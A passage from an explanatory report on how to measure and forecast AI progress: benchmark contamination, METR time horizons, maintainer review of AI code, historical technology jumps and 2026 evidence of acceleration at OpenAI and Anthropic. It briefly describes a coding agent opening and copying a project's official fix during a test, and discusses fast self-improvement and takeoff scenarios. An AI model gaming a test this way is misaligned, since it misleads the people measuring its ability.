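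The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version, SIREN, for teams that search automatically for the best prompt or program. Once the search has finished, SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidates, takes questions that the search never used and splits them into two parts. It uses the candidates' scores on one part to set their weights, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other. It repeats this with many different splits and averages the results. It estimates the margin of error by randomly varying how much each question counts.

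Zhang and colleagues tried this with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it could be too high, and correcting for this sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default. But the correction can also underestimate the winning prompt. In the main experiments, a candidate that scored 70% got only about 11% more weight than one that scored 60%, so the result is close to an average for the whole shortlist. A team that plans to use only its best prompt would learn more by testing that prompt on new questions.

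### Contamination and leakage

Contamination means that test material is in the training data. Developers collect training text from the public web, where benchmarks and discussions of them often appear. A model that has memorized an answer scores the same as one that works it out. Contamination can also lower a model's loss, which is one possible problem with OpenAI's figures for its own code.

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses translations and rewordings. Outsiders, who rarely have the data, can instead give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest, as the Qwen model did with MATH-500. They can also reword the questions. Oh cites research in which accuracy on MMLU fell substantially when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. Such a fall suggests memorisation, although some models are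 sensitive to wording even on questions they have never seen.

New questions give a stronger test if the tester allows for differences in difficulty. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a public test and 65% on questions written after its training ended. An older model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% and 45%. Judging by the older model's scores, the new questions are about five points harder, so contamination might explain about ten points of the new model's 15-point drop. The estimate is rough because the extra difficulty may not affect both models equally.

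Leakage means that the model gets information it wouldn't have in real use. A coding agent might find the official fix in a later version of the project it is supposed to repair. In medicine, scans of the same patient might appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. A tester can check for leakage by removing the suspicious information and running the test again, or by giving the model only that information. If a model sees only the four answer options for each question and picks the right one much more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues. Testers can also read the records of what an agent did, because an agent usually has to open an official fix before copying it.

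Problems like these can make a benchmark stop being useful. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February that contamination and faulty tests have stopped SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, from measuring progress at the frontier.

Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. This is legitimate and produces real skills, but they may be narrower than the score suggests. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, observed that METR then had only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train on for their own reasons.

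### The time horizon as a scale

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × f(log₂ t),

where P is the probability of success, a is the AI's ability, b is a constant and t is the human time for the task. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never slopes downwards.

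The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In an extreme hypothetical case, an AI that solved 49% of the tasks at every length from 2 to 30 minutes would have a horizon of at most 2 minutes, while one that solved 51% would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes, even though the two were almost equally capable.

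The bent curve also predicted results on new families of tasks better than a straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same results, so the reanalysis casts more doubt on the size of earlier gains than on the size of recent ones. It doesn't challenge the exponential trend in METR's chart.

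Nguyen and Fithian also compared the AIs by ability, the a in the formula, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays roughly straight for tasks that take people longer than about 30 hours, the current maximum.

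This reanalysis took the human times as given, although 29% of them are experts' estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how errors in those times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could be from about 4 to 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

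The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every human time is too low by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that varies with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to faster engineers, for example, it would have underestimated the longest times most, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

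The growth rate also depends on how the analyst defines the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, defined it as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The new horizon is where the success curves for AIs and people cross. When the curves have similar slopes, a small shift in either can move the crossing point a long way, so the faster rate is weak evidence that AI was improving more than three times as fast as METR's measure implied.

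METR calculates an AI's 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon doesn't independently confirm the 50% one. METR notes that getting better at the hardest tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes less steep.

The margins of error at the top of the scale are still wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its March analysis, METR reported that fixing a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A correction like that changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

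Measuring tasks by human time may not work outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time poorly predicted whether AIs would succeed on video-understanding tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the kind of task and on which people set the human times. Even within software, METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

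### Whether the score carries over to use

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. The people who maintain these projects have higher standards, because they have to keep working with the code afterwards.

In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge them (accept them into the project). The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance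 rate therefore scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the automatic tests did. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

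Forecasters need to know whether this gap is growing. If it stays constant, the test score overstates the level of ability but still gives the right rate of progress. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. So the gap itself is well supported, but there is only weak evidence that it is growing.

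METR doesn't regard the rejections as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might solve many of the problems with style, and newer models may also do better. But a company that wants to use the code without much human attention can't assume that passing the tests is enough.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR also converted these results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers these figures less stable than its main result, because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths and it had to extrapolate. Converting to horizons can also turn a moderate difference in success rates into a much larger one, in this case about sixfold.

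Many other jobs have no automatic test. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to improve. Companies' records of their own AI use offer one check on whether measured gains extend to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that these records imply far shorter task lengths than extrapolations of METR's chart do.

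METR has begun to test judgement directly. In one task in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and in another task the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the count of useful designs, like an exact-match score, can stay at zero while the designs improve. A forecaster would learn more from the researchers' scores for successive models.

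## Testing whether a trend has broken

Once a gain has survived the earlier checks, a forecaster still has to decide whether it departs from past progress. The size of a jump is

discontinuity in years = (new score − score on the trend line) / earlier yearly rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models have been gaining 15 points a year and the trend line has now reached 160. A new model that scores 165 is 5 points above the line, a discontinuity of four months of progress (5/15 of a year). The jump is measured from the trend line rather than from the previous record. If another model had scored 160 four months ago, exactly on the trend, the line would now be at 165 and the new model would be on it.

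On a trend of 6 points a year, the same 5 points would be ten months of progress. For something that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, the calculation uses doublings instead of points. If horizons double every four months and a new model's horizon is four times as long as the trend predicted, the model is two doublings, or eight months, ahead.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes an equivalent calculation that starts from the last record. In its example, the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The extra 200 units would normally take 100 years, and five have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the calculation subtracts the years since the last record, a sudden catch-up after a century of stagnation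 doesn't count as a discontinuity.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess ratings. The researchers gathered around 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for abrupt graphs. They pursued the ones that seemed likely to contain a jump and that they could find data for. They counted a jump if it represented at least 10 years of progress, and called it large if it represented at least 100. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it.

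They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. Six of the events were:

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
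| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The choice of curve matters too. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the trend was based on warships, whose growth was closer to hyperbolic, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic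 curve.

Several jumps came from technologies that had improved steadily for years before they could compete. Planes became faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Grace argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets as well as planes could have predicted the 1957 jump.

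Other breaks in trend followed new science. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years before the first atomic bomb, which also took a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 money. Physicists had also thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity in an unexpected type of ceramic, and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin. The Paris Gun may not have needed a breakthrough. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians, and earlier gunmakers may have had no reason to build anything like it.

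Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that rapid but lesser-known progress often preceded major advances, and that experts often disagreed until the last moment about what would work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. These patterns are weak warning signs on their own, because the examples are mostly famous successes and nobody has counted how often experts disagreed and no breakthrough followed. Korzekwa sees a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

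A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. However, the researchers usually kept measuring progress against the old rate until the third point of a new, faster trend. A trend that became much steeper without jumping could therefore still register as a jump, so the method produces part of the overlap between jumps and rate changes. Grace describes the finding as a quick observation that needs checking.

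These results don't give a forecaster a base rate for AI. The researchers chose trends because somebody suspected a jump, so 12 in 38 is at best a loose upper limit on how often similar trends contain a large jump. The trends also covered long periods and averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend.

The jump sizes AI Impacts used don't apply well to current AI progress either. The best AI models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the ECI, so a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would be about 140 points. That is about twice the 67-point gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and found no ten-year jump in either. But AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short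 trend, and the best chess program in 2008 was four years ahead. Jumps of a few years would greatly change a forecast of AI progress today.

### Competition or a missing idea

Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether the most important advances in AI will arrive as jumps. Paul Christiano expects competition and many small improvements to keep progress fairly smooth. If a far better and very profitable method were possible, somebody would probably have found a cruder version first and made money from it, so the full version would be a modest step up.

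Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a small team's AI system could improve itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version that doesn't require self-improvement. Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that the human brain proves such a core exists. The brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and the same design let humans learn to farm, do science and build rockets without evolving separately for each. Nobody knows how that design works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

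Byrnes guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass people in essentially every field. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it.

One reply, based on Christiano's argument, is that companies spending billions on AI would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that a proof need not be complicated just because it is hard to find. But neither suitcases nor the hypothesis had attracted nearly as much investment as AI.

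The brain is good evidence that a better algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that discovering it would cause a jump. Korzekwa found that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use. If that held for brain-like AI, developers would have time to notice the first version and compete to improve it. The main disagreement is therefore about how much work it would take to turn a crude first version into a powerful one.

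The two sides make different predictions about the years before very powerful AI. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy during those years, and has proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano's reasoning also implies that rivals will stay close behind the leader. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to become superhuman before anyone puts it to use, so there would be no economic warning and perhaps no close rival. Byrnes also predicts that language models will never be able to start a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, though not against every argument for a jump.

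Steady improvement in language models is compatible with both views until something replaces those models. Historical cases are also inconclusive, because each side can choose a favorable measure after the fact. For example, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. A fair test would fix the measure in advance and use one that developers are working hard to improve, since Christiano's argument applies only to such measures.

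### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had already sped up. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight types of curve to each metric. One was a single straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five allowed progress to speed up continuously. The gentlest was only slightly steeper than a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola,

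y = a + b / (t₀ − t),

which rises without limit as the time t approaches the date t₀.

A curve with more adjustable parameters can usually match past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors, then added the next model and repeated this through the rest of the data. This method is called expanding-window cross-validation. Before starting, Epoch AI chose as its main measure the error over the six months following the data used in each fit.

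Suppose the records at half-year intervals are 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130. A straight line through the first three predicts 115 for the fourth, which is 5 too low. A line refitted to the first four predicts 125 for the fifth, again 5 too low. If a curve that bends upward predicts 117 and 131 for the same two records, its errors are 3 and 1. The usual summary is the root mean square error, which is 5 for the line and √((3² + 1²)/2), or about 2.2, for the curve.

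Epoch AI also checked whether the winner depended on a few data points. It left out one model at a time (or, for daily values, one block containing a tenth of the data) and ranked the curves again each time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

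On three of the four metrics, progress had clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across those three, the best-performing model used separate lines for reasoning models and the others, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves also did well on each metric, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence about whether it is still speeding up. This matters for long forecasts because a straight line and a hyperbola can stay close for months before they diverge.

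WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three metrics that sped up mostly measure mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The metrics also cover many of the same models, so they aren't independent confirmations. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

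### The size of the 2024 shift

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted new trend lines to ECI scores. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, gained about 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and the reasoning line was at 137.3. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

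The steeper slope soon mattered more than the jump. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, and more than 13 of those points came from the steeper slope. At the old rate, gaining 18 points would have taken nearly three years.

The break would have been hard to recognise in September 2024. The best of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was 4 points above the old line but inside the 90% range that Epoch AI calculates for the next non-reasoning record (upper limit about 137.7). The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, well above the upper limit of 139.2. Those limits also use scores from a few later models, so the evidence available at the time was even weaker.

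Rivals caught up quickly, as Christiano's argument would suggest. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 beat o1-mini's score in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record at the end of March. The jump was also tiny compared with the one Byrnes expects. But competition didn't keep the old trend going, and forecasts based on that trend would have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

### How a steady trend can seem to break

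Random ups and downs will make almost any chart bend somewhere. An analyst who spots a bend and then tests for a break at that date will overstate the evidence. If an analyst ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

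In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for a break in a series of 17 record scores. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. When Epoch AI repeated the search on resampled data, the 90% intervals ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

The whole interval for the date of the break falls before the first reasoning models came out, probably because this analysis forced the two lines to meet at the break. When progress jumps and then speeds up, the lines can meet only if the steeper one starts too early. The two lines from September 2026, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini.

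Analysts can avoid searching for the date a trend broke by using a known event, such as the release of a new type of model. But they may have chosen reasoning models because they had already noticed faster progress. The category is also blurred, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and run-time compute in the same months. The September analysis treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so part of the difference between the groups is that one is newer.

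A single model can change the result because the September lines use only 10 non-reasoning models and 13 reasoning models. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next non-reasoning record and scored nearly as high. Removing it raises the non-reasoning rate from 6.4 points a year to about 10.8, which reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3 times and the jump from nine months to between five and six.

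There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out, since it did hold the record for that long. But the calculation shows that non-reasoning models were also improving quickly during 2024. The evidence that progress sped up around then is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning was the only cause.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company improves its internal models steadily and releases the latest one every 12 months. On average, its latest public model is about six months behind its internal one. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to about half a month, which looks like five or six months of extra progress although the company is improving no faster. To correct for this, Epoch AI repeated its test with straight lines drawn between successive records, so that every day had a value, and reached the same broad conclusions.

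For the same reason, a pause between records is weak evidence of a slowdown. In the September data, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 since early June, but o1's record had lasted more than three months during the fast period. The trend also depends on which versions developers release. OpenAI's "pro" models, which use more compute for each answer, set five of the 13 reasoning records. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at the recent rate.

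A steady trend can also seem to flatten when scores on a benchmark approach 100%. The ECI's S-shaped curve corrects for this, but it also turns small score differences near the top into large differences in estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 98% to 99% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%. If the test has 500 questions, that last percentage point is only five more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Adding a harder benchmark can make the trend look steeper, by revealing differences between the newest models that the old tests had hidden.

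Changes to the index cause similar trouble. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI moved to a new statistical method in November 2026. Before comparing later models with the September lines, a forecaster should refit those lines to the revised scores.

Finally, a record that combines several developers can start rising faster when one overtakes another. If the leader is at 140 and gains 6 points a year, while a rival is at 130 and gains 14, the rival takes the lead after 15 months. The record then rises more than twice as fast, although neither developer has changed its pace. Following each developer separately avoids this, as METR did in its estimate for Anthropic. Overtaking can't explain the whole shift of 2024, because in Epoch AI's data OpenAI alone gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and about 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro.

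## Applying the checks to the accelerations reported in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss and METR's study of Anthropic both suggested that AI progress had sped up again. Each follows a single developer, so one company overtaking another can't explain the apparent speedup. In both cases, the evidence for why progress sped up is much weaker than the evidence that it did. The cause matters to a forecaster because a company can clear a backlog of research only once, while help from AI could keep growing.

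### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, which begin with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is lower still, so there is no sign yet that the fall has stopped.

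OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its code, but the models had been trained on different text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things developers adjust. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else, even if its developer kept the test sample out of training. Patel and Han compared their models on benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed text for this reason.

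The choice of baseline also affects the result. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. Part of the 2026 fall in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. GPT-5.5 may have reached that level with much less compute, which would be a real advance in efficiency, but OpenAI's chart can't show this because it plots loss against date.

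Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Suppose that R is the part of the loss that a model can still reduce, and that it shrinks in proportion to C^(−s) as compute C grows. Lowering the loss by d then requires

increase in compute = (R / (R − d))^(1/s).

With invented values of 0.5 for R and 0.1 for s, nine months of progress would take 1.4 times as much compute at the old rate and 14 times as much at the new rate. OpenAI could then have produced the whole fall without any new ideas by increasing its training compute 14-fold in that time.

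A less obvious weakness of the measure is that loss is an average per token, so it changes when a company splits text differently. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the values of −ln p for all the tokens in a file add up to 500. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.500. If the new one splits it into 950, the loss is 0.526, although the model predicts the file just as well. That increase of 0.026 would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate.

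Such a tokenizer change would make the early line too flat and so exaggerate the ratio of seven. It couldn't cause a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful. A few unusually hard files would raise the loss of every model together, so they would barely change the differences between models. The remaining random error could easily misplace one model on the curve, but it is unlikely to explain the long improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code isn't typical even of other code.

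### Catching up after a stall

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that most of the bend has an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that it could not use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend, and GPT-6.2 followed about five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another one between the two models.

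gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The similar losses of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 support it. So does the near absence of progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since a company that was publishing steadily better models by other means had probably not stopped doing research on pretraining.

The explanation can also be tested against future models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, the loss on METR's two lines fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year. If OpenAI's researchers were progressing at about that pace all along, and the company was only slow to put their work into models, the decline should slow to roughly a third of its current rate once the backlog runs out. If AI is speeding up the research itself, the loss should keep falling at its current rate of about 0.156 a year. By November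 2027 the two forecasts would differ by about 0.1, which is large compared with any change before 2026.

The curve is not direct evidence that AI caused the fall. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with help from AI, but that forecast is no reason to credit AI with the progress of early 2026. AI may still have helped, for example by making it quicker to test and combine two years of ideas, so the explanations can both be partly true.

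Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable.

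The stall seems to have contributed to OpenAI's bend, because Anthropic didn't stall and its bend is apparently less sharp. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also started falling faster. That may be due to something both companies share, such as more compute, better data or help from AI.

### Why the capability indices didn't bend

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing the loss, so such a limit would miss those gains. As Lorica summarises the argument, the limit would also give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better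 ways to train models.

The weakness Kaplan describes also works in the other direction. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues use, shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers proposed that this mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. This ability can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly improves, and both indices allow long outputs.

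Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gained 14 points a year on a capability index before 2026, with 12 coming from better use of tokens and 2 from better pretraining. If they now gain 4 points a year from tokens and 10 from pretraining, the total is still 14, so the index continues in a straight line even though the contribution of pretraining has grown fivefold.

METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and called it only a possible explanation. The explanation requires one source of progress to slow at about the time the other speeds up. That could happen if a company moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did. There are simpler possibilities, such as the indices being too noisy to reveal a change within nine months, or the improvement being mostly in predicting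 code. A direct test would be to make every model answer with no reasoning and a strict length limit. If the hypothesis is right, scores on that test should be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then rise steeply.

OpenAI's loss on this sample clearly fell much faster in 2026 than before. How much faster is uncertain because the ratio depends on a nearly flat early trend line, which a stall and a new tokenizer may both have distorted. The cause is disputed. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each model's training compute, its loss per character, and its loss on prose and mathematics written after training ended. Testing the catch-up explanation would also require records of when OpenAI's researchers discovered each improvement and when a model first used it.

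### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR's other case depends on benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, with a workload equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

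The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that rate, Anthropic would be about 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put the company anywhere from five weeks to almost two years ahead. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

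Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list, in general terms, what was missing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is responsible for most of the current speed. Outsiders can look at the chart behind the estimate of 1.9, but they have to take METR's explanation largely on trust.

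The published chart mixes public models with internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and no change of slope afterwards, but the internal models rule that out. Adding the most recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including them is fair only if the dates are comparable. If an analyst plotted older models at their public release and newer ones when they first ran inside the company, the recent trend would look too steep.

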